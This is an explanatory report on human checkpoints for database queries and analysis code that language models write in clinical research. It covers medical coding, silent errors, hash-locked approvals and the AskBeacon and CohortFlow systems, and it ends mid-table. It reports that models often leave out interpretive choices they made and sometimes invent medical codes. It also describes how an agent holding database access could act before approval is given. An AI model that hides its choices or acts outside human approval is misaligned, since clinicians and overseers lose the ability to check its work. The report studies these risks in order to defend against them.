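# Human confirmation of database queries and analysis code written by language models in clinical settings

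## From a clinical question to a number

Hospitals and health services keep patient records in databases. People who do research, plan services or audit care use these databases to find out, for example, how many patients have a given disease, how many of them get the recommended drug, and whether that share differs between districts. Answering such questions takes a short program in a language the database software can run. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now write that program from a question in ordinary English.

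Some systems that use language models pause at set points until a person confirms, changes or rejects what the model proposes, such as a list of medical codes or a piece of code. This report calls each such pause a checkpoint. Programmers also use the term for a saved program state that lets a program resume after a crash, but this report does not use it in that sense. The report covers questions about groups of patients, not the diagnosis or treatment of individuals.

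### What the database holds

An electronic health record database is a collection of tables. One table has a row for each patient, with details such as year of birth and sex. Others have a row for each diagnosis, prescription, laboratory result or visit, and every row includes the patient's ID number. A person with a long illness may have one row in the first table and thousands in the rest. Moeller-Grell, Shenzhang and colleagues (2026) report in *FastOMOP* that the database at Lancashire Teaching Hospitals, in the north of England, covers more than two million patients and takes in new data every day.

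Nobody recorded this data for research, so researchers have to infer illnesses from paperwork. *Defining Cohorts*, Kostka's chapter in the handbook of the research collaboration OHDSI (Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics), gives the example of angioedema, a sudden swelling under the skin. An insurer's database has a row for every bill, and a bill with that diagnosis may come from a follow-up visit for an old episode. A researcher who wants new episodes may therefore have to count only diagnoses made in an emergency room.

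Most of these tables hold codes instead of words. SNOMED CT is a coding system for clinical findings, in which type 2 diabetes has the code 44054006. According to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026), it gives different specialties and hospitals a common language for storing and retrieving clinical data. RxNorm, which the National Library of Medicine's *RxNorm Overview* describes as a normalized naming system for generic and branded drugs, lets software link a brand name on a prescription to the ingredient in the tablet.

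Ostropolets, who leads the vocabulary chapter of the OHDSI handbook, traces such coding systems back to the London Bills of Mortality, which in 1660 sorted deaths into 62 diseases. By 2025 OHDSI was distributing more than 140 vocabularies. Atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart rhythm, is 427.31 in one of them, G573000 in another and 49436004 in SNOMED CT, so a query written for one hospital's codes may find no patients at another.

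The usual remedy is OMOP (Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership), a common table layout and vocabulary into which a hospital converts its records. OMOP aims to have a single standard entry for each concept, meaning a medical idea with an identifier in a coding system, and the conversion maps all equivalent codes to that entry. The standard entries come mostly from SNOMED CT for conditions and RxNorm for drugs. Moeller-Grell and colleagues report that networks using OMOP cover nearly one billion patients in 83 countries.

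A query usually needs more than one concept, because clinicians record the same disease at different levels of detail. The full list of codes chosen to represent one clinical idea is called a concept set. People usually build one by picking a broad concept, including everything below it in the vocabulary's hierarchy, and removing the branches that do not belong. Kostka's example includes "myocardial infarction" (heart attack) and all its narrower concepts, then removes "old myocardial infarction" and all of its narrower concepts. Those two lines expand to nearly a hundred standard concepts, which cover hundreds of codes in the original records.

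A cohort is the group of patients a query selects. Kostka points out that a concept set alone does not define a cohort, because someone still has to specify whether to count only the first occurrence of its codes or any occurrence, and within what period.

### One question, step by step

Metformin is a standard first drug for type 2 diabetes, and a clinician might ask how many patients with the disease take it. Moeller-Grell and colleagues give almost the same question as an example of a closed, well-defined one, the kind their system can handle. Even so, somebody has to make a decision at every step of turning the question into a number.

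The first decisions are about what the words in the question mean. "Patients" could mean everyone who ever appeared in the records or only those alive and registered today. "Take" could mean a prescription at any time, a current prescription, or a tablet swallowed, which the database does not record. Traditionally, the clinician who asked the question settled such points, often in conversation with an analyst. In *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) logged what physicians, nurses and data staff typed into a system that could ask questions back. It asked for clarification after 40 of 161 freely worded questions (24.8%), but after only 1 of 56 questions that the researchers had fully specified in advance. The most common ambiguity was who belonged in the cohort, followed by how to define a measure and what unit to count or group by.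 These figures measure how often one system asked for clarification, so the true share of ambiguous questions could be higher or lower, but the gap between the two kinds of question is still good evidence that freely worded questions are more often ambiguous.

The next step is to choose the codes. *ClinQueryAgent* (Boyle, Dranfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a health service in Nottinghamshire, England, whose analysts maintain 16,452 ready-made concept sets. A search for "diabetes" among them returns 407 results. The set for type 2 diabetes contains 163 codes, one of which means "history of diabetes type 2". Anyone who uses this set is therefore making a clinical judgement, knowingly or not, about whether to count patients whose diabetes is in remission. Selecting metformin and everything below it in the drug hierarchy also selects tablets that combine metformin with a second drug, which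 is probably right for this question but wrong for a study of metformin alone. Clinicians and analysts have usually drawn up the list of codes together, because the clinician knows which meanings belong and the analyst knows the vocabulary.

Next, someone sets the conditions that combine the concept sets. A patient must have both the diagnosis and the drug, because doctors also prescribe metformin for other conditions, such as polycystic ovary syndrome. "Take" also needs a time window. The Nottinghamshire service counts a patient as taking the diabetes drug semaglutide if it appears in their record in the last three months. The same rule for metformin would miss a patient who collected a six-month supply more than three months ago. In a research study, clinicians share these choices with an epidemiologist or statistician, and some are clearly discretionary. When Kostka builds a cohort of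 people starting a blood-pressure drug, the definition requires 365 days of earlier records for each patient, and Kostka leaves that number to the study team.

Writing the query has been the data analyst's job. Nearly all of these databases understand SQL (Structured Query Language), in which a person states which tables to use, how to match their rows, which rows to keep and what to compute. On an OMOP database, with the two concept sets stored as small tables, the query could look like this:

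```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT d.person_id)
FROM condition_occurrence AS d
JOIN drug_exposure AS m ON m.person_id = d.person_id
WHERE d.condition_concept_id IN (SELECT concept_id FROM diabetes_set)
  AND m.drug_concept_id IN (SELECT concept_id FROM metformin_set)
  AND m.drug_exposure_start_date >= CURRENT_DATE - INTERVAL '3 months';
```

The second and third lines pair every diagnosis row with every drug row of the same patient. The lines after WHERE keep only the pairs in which the diagnosis is type 2 diabetes and the drug is metformin with a recent start date. The first line counts the patients who remain, and DISTINCT makes it count each patient only once. Without DISTINCT, the query would count a patient with three diabetes rows and four recent metformin rows twelve times, once for each pair.

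The query runs in seconds or minutes, but somebody has to allow it first. *Evaluating the informatics for integrating biology and the bedside system* (2009) describes how this traditionally worked at one institution: researchers filed a request, an ethics board reviewed it, and the data warehouse team prepared the dataset. The analyst who ran the query was also the first to see the number and notice if it looked odd.

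The work up to this point is extraction, which means selecting and retrieving records or counts. The next step is analysis, which means computing, comparing or plotting with the extracted data, and statisticians have traditionally done it. A count needs almost no analysis. But the person who asked will often want a percentage next, and a percentage needs a denominator. Should it include patients diagnosed last week, or those whose kidneys are too weak for metformin? *ASCENT* (Ziletti, D'Ambrosi and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example, a cervical screening rate, which is wrong if the denominator includes women whose cervix was removed in a hysterectomy.

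In practice the work was never divided this neatly, and it was slow. *Enhancing research support services in health organizations* (2024) reports on a support desk for hospital researchers that received about 500 requests a year, covering study design and statistics as well as data, and closed 80% of them within one to three months. *Bridging the gap* (2022), from a medical centre where data requests were rising steeply, mentions a communication gap between researchers and the analysts who serve them.

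### Querying without SQL

Hospitals tried to shorten the queue long before language models. i2b2 (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside), Leaf and ATLAS let users build a cohort on screen without writing SQL. In i2b2 and Leaf, the user drags medical concepts, such as "type 2 diabetes" and "metformin", from the left side of the screen into separate boxes on the right, then presses a button to get a count. ATLAS, the OHDSI tool, uses forms and menus instead.

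The software writes the SQL, but the user still has to choose the codes and set the conditions. In ATLAS, for example, the user cannot directly exclude patients with earlier treatment and must instead require "exactly 0 occurrences" of the treatment before the start date. Dobbins (2023), in *Explainable query generation for cohort discovery and biomedical reasoning using natural language*, lists further limits of i2b2 and Leaf: a fairly steep learning curve, no nested logic (an OR inside an AND inside a NOT), and too few boxes for a clinical trial with tens of criteria. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Curation of EHR Dataset via Large Language Models under Environmental Constraints*, object that users of all three tools must still think in terms of database structure and formal logic. Dobbins and Xiong et al. both propose replacements, so they have reason to emphasize the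 faults, although Dobbins helped to develop Leaf and knows it well. By contrast, *An interactive dashboard for analyzing user interaction patterns* (2024) calls i2b2 easy to use after initial training.

### Handing the steps to a language model

A language model can take over most of this chain. In the simplest arrangement, that of Xiong and colleagues, the software sends the model the user's question, the names and columns of the database's tables, and two worked examples that resemble the question. The model first lists the tables it needs and then writes the SQL. The hospital's own computer runs the query, so no patient data reach the model. If the query fails, the error message goes back to the model for a second attempt. In a further request, the model picks a suitable chart. Boyle and colleagues instead have the model write a logical form, which is a query made of named concepts joined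 by AND, OR and NOT, such as "Diabetes 2 AND Semaglutide". Ordinary software then compiles it into SQL. In the system of Ziletti and colleagues, which the drug company Bayer uses, the model looks up codes, runs a query, inspects the result and revises.

It is easy to see why these systems appeal to hospitals. Most of the physicians Lee and colleagues recruited for their main study used record systems almost daily but knew little SQL. Moeller-Grell and colleagues note that turning records into evidence takes clinical, epidemiological and technical skills that few people combine. The Nottinghamshire system produces a query in about 15 seconds. Bayer's users reported that in guided sessions they finished work that would ordinarily take days or weeks of writing SQL and compiling code lists, though this is their own estimate and not a timed comparison. The quality of the generated queries varies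 with the system and the question. *A method to enable clinical and translational research teams* (2026) reports on seventeen research databases set up for different medical teams. It concludes that tools alone do not enable non-specialists to use record data, and that clinicians, biostatisticians and informaticians have to work on it together.

### Visible and silent errors

Queries written by a model can contain two kinds of error, and the difference matters to a reviewer. A visible error causes a crash, a timeout or an empty result. For example, if the model uses a date function that the database software does not have, the query stops with an error message. A silent error occurs when a query or program runs but returns a plausible, wrong answer. Ziletti and colleagues saw queries that counted individual billing records when the question was about hospitalizations. One hospital stay can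 generate many bills, so the count was wrong, and nothing on the screen indicated the error.

Xiong and colleagues classified their own system's failures and found many of both kinds, visible and silent. Syntax errors, such as the unknown date function, made up 35%. Another 10% came from values that did not match the database exactly, such as "height" where the table has "height (cm)", and these often produced an empty table. Wrong rankings made up 27%, mostly in questions asking for a set number of "top" items, where the query cut the list at a fixed length and dropped items tied for last place. This may not always be an error, since Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that such questions allow more than one reading. They found the wrong rankings by comparing results with the test's correct answers, which a hospital asking a new question does not have. Ziletti and colleagues report that the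 mistakes that mattered in two months of real use at Bayer were the silent ones, though they give no count.

The same mistake can be easy or hard to notice, depending on where in a query it occurs. Suppose the model picks a code for type 2 diabetes that the hospital never uses. A query for patients with diabetes would return zero, which anyone would notice. A query for patients without diabetes would exclude nobody, so the count would be too high but look normal.

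## What a checkpoint is, and why extraction is separated from analysis

Because silent errors give no sign of themselves, somebody has to go looking for them, and the best time is before the query runs. Many systems now ask for a person's approval at that point. Some of these requests give the person a real chance to stop a wrong query and some do not, so a usable definition of a checkpoint has to be stricter than "the system asks first". A checkpoint has to meet four conditions:

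1. The system stops, and does not continue until a person responds.
2. It shows the person the thing that will determine the result.
3. The person can change that thing or reject it.
4. What runs afterwards is exactly what the person approved.

### What the conditions require

A language model that works as an agent, choosing and carrying out its own actions, may be able to reach the database without stopping for human review. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in software development. In the past, the programmer who approved a change to shared code usually also held the login that put it into effect, so approving and acting went together. An agent may hold that login itself and can then put the change into effect while the programmer is still reading it. A hospital has this problem if the model's software holds the database password.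 The paper proposes giving the login only to a small separate program that does not act until it finds a valid approval.

The reviewer needs to see different things on the screen depending on how the system builds its queries. If the model writes SQL, the reviewer needs to see both the SQL and the code lists it refers to, because together they determine the result. For example, the metformin query above names a table called `diabetes_set`, and a reviewer who reads only the query cannot tell whether "history of diabetes type 2" is among the codes in that table. If software compiles the SQL from a logical form, the reviewer needs to see the logical form and the code lists, and can skip the SQL if someone has tested the compiler.

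One general software standard comes close to requiring this. The Model Context Protocol (2025), a set of rules for connecting language models to outside tools such as databases, recommends that software show users a tool's inputs before sending them and ask for confirmation of sensitive operations. For a database tool, the input would normally be the query. But the recommendation is not binding, and its stated purpose is to prevent data leaks, so a developer could follow it without thinking about wrong queries.

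If a reviewer accepts nine of ten conditions and corrects the tenth, a model that rewrites the whole query may alter the other nine, and the reviewer has to read them all again. *CohortFlow* (Chen, Serapio and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having the model write a structured list of requirements and, when a user types a correction, change only the requirements concerned. The others keep their stored form, and the software discards only the earlier results that depended on the change. In 100 scenarios based on clinical trial criteria, a small model was about as accurate this way as when it rewrote everything (77.0% against 76.4%, on a score that penalizes both missing and wrong requirements), and the average wait for a correction was 44% to 65% shorter. For a reviewer, the larger benefit is probably not having to recheck the conditions already accepted.

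### Hard cases

At a checkpoint, the system stops, shows the user what will determine the result, offers a way to refuse, and, if the user approves, runs what it showed. For example, a clinician who cannot read SQL might type the metformin question, get back twenty lines of SQL and the code lists, and press Run. This is still a checkpoint if the screen also offered a way to refuse. The definition doesn't depend on how well the user reviews what is shown. If it did, the same screen would be a checkpoint for an analyst but not for a clinician. A checkpoint may therefore catch no errors.

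Other systems show the user a sentence instead of the SQL, such as "Patients with type 2 diabetes who currently take metformin". If a language model wrote both the sentence and the SQL, approving the sentence is not a checkpoint on the query. The SQL determines the result, and it may differ from the sentence or specify something the sentence leaves vague. For example, the SQL might define "currently" as within the last three months or within the last twelve.

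Models' responses to users often omit such choices. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) tested this on public databases with requests that left one calculation open. One request was for the average rental price of films per day. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. Averaging the two daily prices gives $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average duration gives $1.50. A request for a hospital's average length of stay leaves a similar choice between averaging over all stays and averaging over patients.

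Xu and colleagues instructed four current models to state any assumption that a request left open and to supply SQL for other readings. Across 204 tests, the models mentioned the open choice in only 38% to 70% of cases, depending on the model. When asked for just the reading they had left out, they got it right 72% to 94% of the time, so a stronger model would not necessarily give users a fuller account of its choices.

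A reviewer can still approve a sentence if fixed software links it to the query. Xu and colleagues wrote software for their own tests that turns a query into an exact description covering filters, joins, missing values and ties. The same SQL always produces the same words. The Nottinghamshire system works in the other direction, with software that compiles the query from the logical form, which people can read. In both arrangements, the text the reviewer reads matches the query unless the software has a bug.

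The next hard case is a query that the model writes again after a person has approved it, because the SQL that runs may differ from the SQL the person saw. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi (2026), in *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models*, help to explain why the two can differ by distinguishing ambiguity in the question from instability in the model. A question about patients "over 18" with atopic dermatitis, a form of eczema, is ambiguous because it could refer to age at diagnosis or age today. To measure instability, they fix one interpretation, have the model write several queries for it, run them all and compare the answers. If the answers vary, the model is unstable on that question. So even a user who has cleared up every ambiguity cannot assume that a second query will match the first.

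A developer can cause this without meaning to. LangGraph is a toolkit from the company LangChain for building systems of this kind. It has a function, `interrupt`, that pauses a program, saves its state and waits for a person, indefinitely if necessary. According to LangChain's documentation, the program does not resume at the line where it paused. It restarts the whole step, and everything before the pause runs again. Suppose that a developer puts writing, approval and running into a single step:

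```python
def write_approve_run(state):
    sql = model.write_query(state["question"])
    approved = interrupt(sql)
    if approved:
        return database.run(sql)
```

The person sees the SQL from the first pass through this step. After approval, the step restarts, the model writes a new query, and that new query goes to the database. The two versions may well be identical in testing, so the flaw can go unnoticed for a long time. The fix is to write the query in a separate, earlier step, so that LangGraph saves its text before the pause.

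A milder form of the problem appears when a system offers the user two readings of a question and then rewrites the question to match the one the user chose. Xu and colleagues found that the rewrite usually preserves the user's choice but can change a formula or drop a column. When they instead kept the original request and added the choice as a single clause, the models computed the chosen reading correctly 8.5 to 10.5 percentage points more often.

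Bindschaedler and colleagues propose a stricter guarantee that what runs is what the person approved. When the person approves a text, their design computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the text changes, and stores it in a record that software can add to but not alter. The program that holds the login then computes the fingerprint of what it is about to run, and refuses to run it if the two differ. If the reviewer edited the text, the record holds fingerprints of the original, the edit and the outcome. An ordinary log entry that records only that Alice approved something doesn't give this protection, because it doesn't identify what she approved.

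The evidence for this design is limited. Bindschaedler and colleagues reconstructed approval records from 271,035 past decisions in code review, translation and writing assistance, but did not test the design in a working system or on clinical queries. They also had irreversible actions in mind, such as publishing an article. A query that only reads data changes nothing in the database, although a hospital cannot easily take back a number it has published. Comparing fingerprints is routine computing and would work on SQL as on any other text.

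A query can retrieve different records later even if its text hasn't changed. The metformin query counts back three months from the current date, so if someone approves it on Friday and it runs on Monday, it covers a different period. At a hospital that adds records every day, it also searches different data. LangChain similarly warns developers not to assume that the outside world is unchanged after a long pause. A strict checkpoint would therefore fix the date and the version of the data along with the text.

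Finally, some systems run the query immediately and show the count and the SQL together for review. Because the system does not stop before running the query, this review can be a checkpoint only on the use of the answer, and only if nothing leaves the system until a person accepts it. Seeing the answer helps reviewers catch some errors, such as an implausible count of zero, but it also tempts them to judge the query by its result. They may approve a wrong query because it returns the figure they expected, or keep revising a correct one because its result surprised them. It seems safer to approve the query first and reopen it if the result looks odd.

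### AskBeacon, step by step

AskBeacon's designers keep extraction apart from analysis so that an expert can check the work in between. Few other designers give human checking as the reason for a system's structure. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, led the work, which Wickramarachchi, Tonni and colleagues (2024) first described in the preprint *AskBeacon*.

The system answers questions about collections of genetic data, which also record participants' diseases and characteristics. It uses Beacon, a protocol that the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health designed so that institutions could query one another's collections. A Beacon request resembles a form with a limited set of fields, so it is much simpler than a typical SQL query on hospital records, where the model can combine tables in any way SQL allows.

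When a user types a question, a language model first decides whether it is a question that Beacon could answer at all. In one version of the design, four separate prompts then fill in the form. One is for the scope, meaning the kind of thing the answer should list, such as individuals, tissue samples or genetic variants. Another is for the granularity: full records, a count, or just yes or no. The remaining prompts pick out the variant fields, which give a position in the genome, and the filters, which are conditions such as a disease. Wickramarachchi and colleagues give these examples:

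| Question | Scope | Granularity | Variant fields | Filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which individuals have a diagnosis of hereditary cancer? | individuals | records | none | hereditary cancers |
| What variants lie on chromosome 7 between positions 500,000 and 510,000? | genomic variants | records | chromosome 7, start 500,000, end 510,000 | none |

The prompts for scope, granularity and variant fields include an instruction to answer "unknown" when unsure. In a second version of the design, the model writes SQL, but no database runs it. Software parses the SQL and copies its values into the same form.

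A filter such as "renal failure" has to be converted from a phrase into a code before Beacon can use it. In an article for developers, CSIRO describes software that converts the phrase and every label in the collection's index into lists of numbers representing their meaning, then finds the closest labels. For "renal failure", the three best matches were renal failure itself, alcoholic liver damage, and hyperkalaemia, which is too much potassium in the blood. The software can then either fill in the form automatically or let the user choose from the matches. Choosing requires the user to compare the options, whereas a user who receives a completed form only has to notice any error, and may miss it.

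AskBeacon then prompts the user to confirm what the model has inferred, including the codes and the positions in the genome. This check matters because in tests the models sometimes missed terms or added their own. CSIRO considers a completed form the best way for people to read a query. A form also suits a checkpoint well because it shows the fields that determine the result, and a clinician can read most of them without knowing a programming language.

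After confirmation, the language model takes no further part in the extraction. A software development kit, a fixed set of ready-made commands, inserts the scope and filters into a request and sends it. The kit uses the user's login session, so it can retrieve only what that user could have retrieved without AskBeacon. The data come back as a table.

Analysis is available only for collections that release exact numbers. It starts with a new request, such as a pie chart of participants by chromosomal sex. A second prompt gives the model this request and the format of the table, but not its rows. The format includes whether a column holds plain text or something more complicated. The prompt instructs the model not to invent data and to use only four common Python libraries. The model returns Python code, a list of the files the code will create, a short list of its assumptions, and a list of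 points the user may need to adjust. AskBeacon adds the last two lists to the script as comments and opens the script in an editor.

The assumptions have the same weakness as a model's paraphrase of a query, even though they seem very helpful to someone who cannot follow the code. The model wrote them, and nothing ensures that they match what the code does. For example, a script might count some participants twice despite a comment that it counts each one once.

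Before the script runs, software scans it and removes any code it classes as harmful. The script then runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that keeps it away from other files and programs. The user sees the output and any error messages, and can revise the code. The scan is a sensible precaution, but if it removes a line after the user has read and approved the script, the script that runs will differ from the one the user approved. Wickramarachchi and colleagues do not say whether the user sees the shortened script. Scanning the script before it reaches the editor would avoid this problem, as would blocking a suspicious script and sending it back to the user.

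### From confirmation to optional review

Wickramarachchi and colleagues write in the preprint that AskBeacon displays the analysis code "for the user to confirm or adjust", and that users can amend it in the editor. This suggests two checkpoints, one for the form and one for the code.

In *AskBeacon*, the version published in the journal *Bioinformatics* four months later, Wickramarachchi, Tonni and colleagues (2025) keep that phrase but qualify it. They write that users "with programming capability" can review and amend the code before it runs, and they call this step optional. The caption of the main figure also describes code verification as optional. For the form, however, they still say that the user verifies every inference.

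The published paper's wording is the more realistic of the two. AskBeacon is for clinicians and researchers who want answers without writing programs, and many of them could run a page of Python but not check it. But if review is optional, the system does not have to stop for it, so the analysis step has no checkpoint in the sense defined above. The user of the published system has confirmed which participants the chart covers but may have confirmed nothing about how the code computed it. Perhaps only the description changed, and the software worked this way from the start.

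### Three separations that are easy to confuse

AskBeacon separates extraction from analysis, the language model from the data, and writing a query from running it. These three separations are independent and each protects against a different risk, though accounts of such systems often treat them as a single safety feature.

Separating extraction from analysis fixes the group of patients before anyone computes anything about them. A clinician can check the codes and leave the statistics to a statistician. If a chart looks wrong, the team can find out whether the error is in the selection or the calculation, and any redrawn charts start from the same patients. However, analysis code can still change the group. A command that drops rows with missing values would remove every patient without a recorded weight, and the chart would then describe a smaller and perhaps healthier or sicker group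 than the clinician approved. Wickramarachchi and colleagues plan to let users combine extraction and analysis in one conversation while keeping the human checks. The system would then have to make clear which of the two a user is confirming.

Keeping the model away from patient rows protects privacy. The clearest example is CELEC, a system in which Xiong and colleagues show the model only table names, column names and the data type of each column. Charts don't require showing it patient rows either, because the model only names a chart type and the columns for the axes, and fixed functions draw the chart. Error messages returned to the model may leave a small privacy gap, since they sometimes quote the value that caused the failure.

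Xiong and colleagues describe no step at which the user confirms the SQL. They want to free users from having to understand query logic at all, and they do not show users the error messages. CELEC gave the right result on 81% of 707 test questions. The other 19% were wrong or failed, even though no patient data had reached the model. The separation may have caused some of these failures, such as the mismatched "height" values, because the model cannot look up how a table's entries are worded.

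When writing a query is separated from running it, the model produces text and other software controls whether and how that text is run. This limits the damage a bad query can do. In Moeller-Grell and colleagues' system, the model that writes SQL can reach the database only through a server with two tools, one that describes the tables and one that runs queries on approved tables. Both tools are read-only, so the model cannot delete or alter a record, but it can still run a wrong query at any time.

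A stronger version also stops the model from writing SQL. In CohortFlow, as in AskBeacon, the model fills in a structured specification and fixed software builds the query from it. The obvious place for a checkpoint is between the specification and the query, but a system can run without one there. When Chen and colleagues tested whether their software could execute its specifications, they replaced human confirmation of medical terms with a rule that took the top-ranked match. All 13 cohort definitions ran successfully, but they did not assess whether the resulting groups of patients were clinically correct.

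CohortFlow also shows that a system can prevent its model from writing SQL and still let it read patient data. Some criteria depend on free text, so the software passes the model excerpts from clinical notes.

| | AskBeacon | CELEC | CohortFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction separate from analysis | Yes | Yes | Extraction only |
| Model kept from patient data | Yes | Yes | No, it reads excerpts from notes |
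| What writes the database query | Fixed software, from a confirmed form | The language model | Fixed software, from the model's specification |
| Human confirmation | Required for the form, optional for the code | None | For some medical terms, automated in the execution test |

### What "deterministic" means

Wickramarachchi and colleagues state that running requests through the fixed kit guarantees deterministic results, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. This is an advantage over asking a language model to write a new query each time, but it does not guarantee accuracy. If the form contains the code for alcoholic liver damage instead of the one for renal failure, and the user does not notice, the kit will retrieve people with liver damage every time it runs that form.

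The guarantee applies only after the form is complete, and a language model fills in the form. The same question asked on two different days could therefore lead to two different forms, and the kit would execute each one faithfully. Even the same form can give different results if the data have changed.

Determinism gives people a chance to find an error later. A colleague who doubts a figure can rerun the same request, get the same figure, and change one field at a time until the cause is clear. If a model wrote new SQL each time, the error might not recur when someone looked for it.

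### The argument for trusting a confirmed answer

People who say that human confirmation makes an answer trustworthy are relying on an argument with four premises:

1. If the model has made an error, the error is contained in what the reviewer sees.
2. The reviewer recognises the error, and corrects or rejects the proposal.
3. What the reviewer approves is what runs.
4. A correct query gives a correct answer, and one that is safe to release.

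Any one of these can fail while the others hold. In the metformin example, a wrong code might sit inside a concept set that the screen shows only by name. The clinician might see the three-month window and not think of patients who collect six months of tablets at a time. How often reviewers catch such errors has to be measured. The system might also write the query again after the clinician approves it. Even if everything goes as planned, the count might leave out people who get their metformin from a clinic whose records are not in the database. A correct count, broken down by village, might also show a single patient in one village, whom the neighbours could identify.

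Engineers can almost guarantee the third premise by saving the approved query, locking the date and the data, and blocking anything else from running. The other premises depend on how much the screen shows, what the reviewer knows, and how well the records describe the patients.

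## Confirming the medical terms

In 2025 a pharmacist in Nottinghamshire asked the local health service's query assistant "how many patients are prescribed PERT". PERT is pancreatic enzyme replacement therapy, capsules of digestive enzymes for people whose pancreas makes too few of them. Boyle and colleagues report that the assistant instead counted patients taking pertuzumab, a breast cancer drug. The query ran and returned a number with no sign of the error. The developers found it among answers users had marked as not useful. Users rated only 47 of 354 conversations, so similar mistakes may have gone unreported.

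Boyle and colleagues do not explain the mistake, but it probably came from the way the assistant's search tool matches text. The tool finds concepts whose names contain the letters the model enters, so a search for "pert" would return "pertuzumab". The name of the concept the pharmacist wanted may not contain those letters, because British pharmacies dispense these enzymes as pancreatin, often under the brand name Creon.

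To expose the error, the confirmation screen had to show what the assistant had matched "PERT" to, for example "PERT: pertuzumab, a breast cancer drug". Asking the pharmacist to confirm "patients prescribed PERT" would not have exposed it, since those were the pharmacist's own words. A pharmacist would almost certainly have rejected the pertuzumab match, but a manager checking the drugs budget might have accepted it unless the screen also offered pancreatic enzymes as another possible meaning.

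### From a phrase to a list of codes

To turn a phrase into a concept set, a system has to work out what any abbreviation stands for, find candidate concepts in the vocabulary, choose the right standard concept and add the narrower codes beneath it, and it can make a mistake at each of these steps.

Abbreviations are hard because the same letters can have several meanings. Fang, Idnay and colleagues (2022), in *Combining human and machine intelligence for clinical trial eligibility querying*, give the example of "AD", which can mean Alzheimer's disease or adrenal adenoma, a benign tumour of the adrenal gland. In the text of an Alzheimer's trial, the surrounding words make the meaning clear to a human reader and probably to a current language model. But the pharmacist's question was one line long, and nothing in it suggested the pancreas.

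Software can search for candidate terms by spelling or by meaning. Searching for an exact spelling misses synonyms, while a looser search returns names that are similar only in spelling. *MTDiag* (2026), which describes a collection of diagnostic cases, reports both problems with the search service of the UMLS (Unified Medical Language System), a US thesaurus that links many medical vocabularies. A search by meaning, like AskBeacon's, could connect "pancreatic enzyme replacement" with "pancreatin", but its closest match may still be wrong.

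Candidate concepts with similar names can mean different things. USAGI, an older matching tool from the OHDSI community, once matched "human immunodeficiency virus (HIV)" to "Human immunodeficiency virus contact". That concept records contact with the virus, but the trial that used the phrase concerned infection.

Leaving out the narrower codes can make a query's results badly wrong. Clinicians prescribe pancreatin, for example, as a capsule of a particular strength, and each strength has its own code. A query for the general pancreatin code alone could miss nearly every patient, even though the name on the screen would be correct.

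### How well models choose terms

Language models cannot reliably recall medical codes. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) had three models label the medical terms in hospital discharge summaries with SNOMED CT codes. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026. When they worked from memory, 11% to 19% of the codes they wrote did not exist in the required edition. *MTDiag* reports the same problem in MedGemma, Google's open medical model, which confidently invented UMLS identifiers.

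Short abbreviations for blood tests caused the most trouble. For instance, GPT-5.2 sometimes labelled MCV, the average size of a person's red blood cells, with a code from LOINC, a separate vocabulary for laboratory tests and measurements. Some of those codes meant MCV, but one meant the largest dimension of a tumour.

The invented codes almost disappeared when software searched the vocabulary and gave the models five candidates for each term. GPT-5.2 then produced none, and the two Claude models produced one each. But the models also chose the right code less often. Only 16% to 20% of their labels matched the reference answers, compared with 68% to 72% in the closest comparison without a search. This is probably because the search compared the note's wording only with official names, so the right concept was often missing from the five candidates. In those cases, a person choosing from the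 same five could not have picked the right concept either.

These percentages are a poor guide to how often the models were clinically wrong. Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing tool, and software supplied many of the reference labels, which they acknowledge favours their own product. Choosing a slightly broader concept than the reference counted as an error. The test also left out drugs, so it doesn't show how the models would handle a case like PERT.

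Some developers therefore don't let the model supply codes. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), which describes a set of artificial patient records, discards every SNOMED code the model proposes and keeps only the name. Software first looks for an exact match among the official names and synonyms. If a diagnosis is still unmatched, the software tries a published table that links US billing codes to SNOMED. After that it accepts a nearly identical spelling, and as a last resort the concept closest in meaning, if the similarity is above a set threshold. This method prevents invented codes, but it can still select the wrong SNOMED code.

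The most direct comparison with older software comes from Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Automating Clinical Trial Criteria Conversion*. They had GPT-4 (a March 2024 version) and USAGI choose an OMOP concept for each of 357 terms from the entry criteria of 30 trials in breast cancer, diabetes and heart disease. Two clinical experts then agreed on the best concept for each term. GPT-4 was right on 173 terms (48.5%) and USAGI on 114 (32.0%). GPT-4 did best on drugs (16 of 22, or 72.7%) and worst on measurements such as laboratory tests (31 of 81, or 38.3%). The experts saw both systems' choices while deciding, which may have drawn them towards one of those choices and made both systems look slightly better than they were.

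Showing the clinician USAGI's suggestion alongside GPT-4's would probably have helped very little. The published numbers imply that USAGI was right on only two terms that GPT-4 got wrong. GPT-4 was right on 61 of the 243 terms that USAGI got wrong, and both were wrong on the other 182, just over half of all the terms. USAGI can list more than one match, and a longer list would probably have contained the right concept more often, but the study used only the top match.

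Boyle and colleagues tested drug names separately, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast, inexpensive Google model from 2025. They wrote 100 questions of the form "List patients who take X", with X a random brand name from a UK medicines agency list. The local concepts use generic names, so the system had to work out, for example, that Ozempic is semaglutide.

They scored the answers by comparing groups of patients instead of codes, since different codes can select the same people. Precision is the share of the patients found who belong in the correct group, and recall is the share of the correct group that the query found. Suppose 100 patients take a drug and a query returns 80 people, 60 of whom take it. Precision is 60/80, or 0.75, and recall is 60/100, or 0.60. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

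F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a query cannot score well by returning everyone or only a few obvious cases.

| System | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
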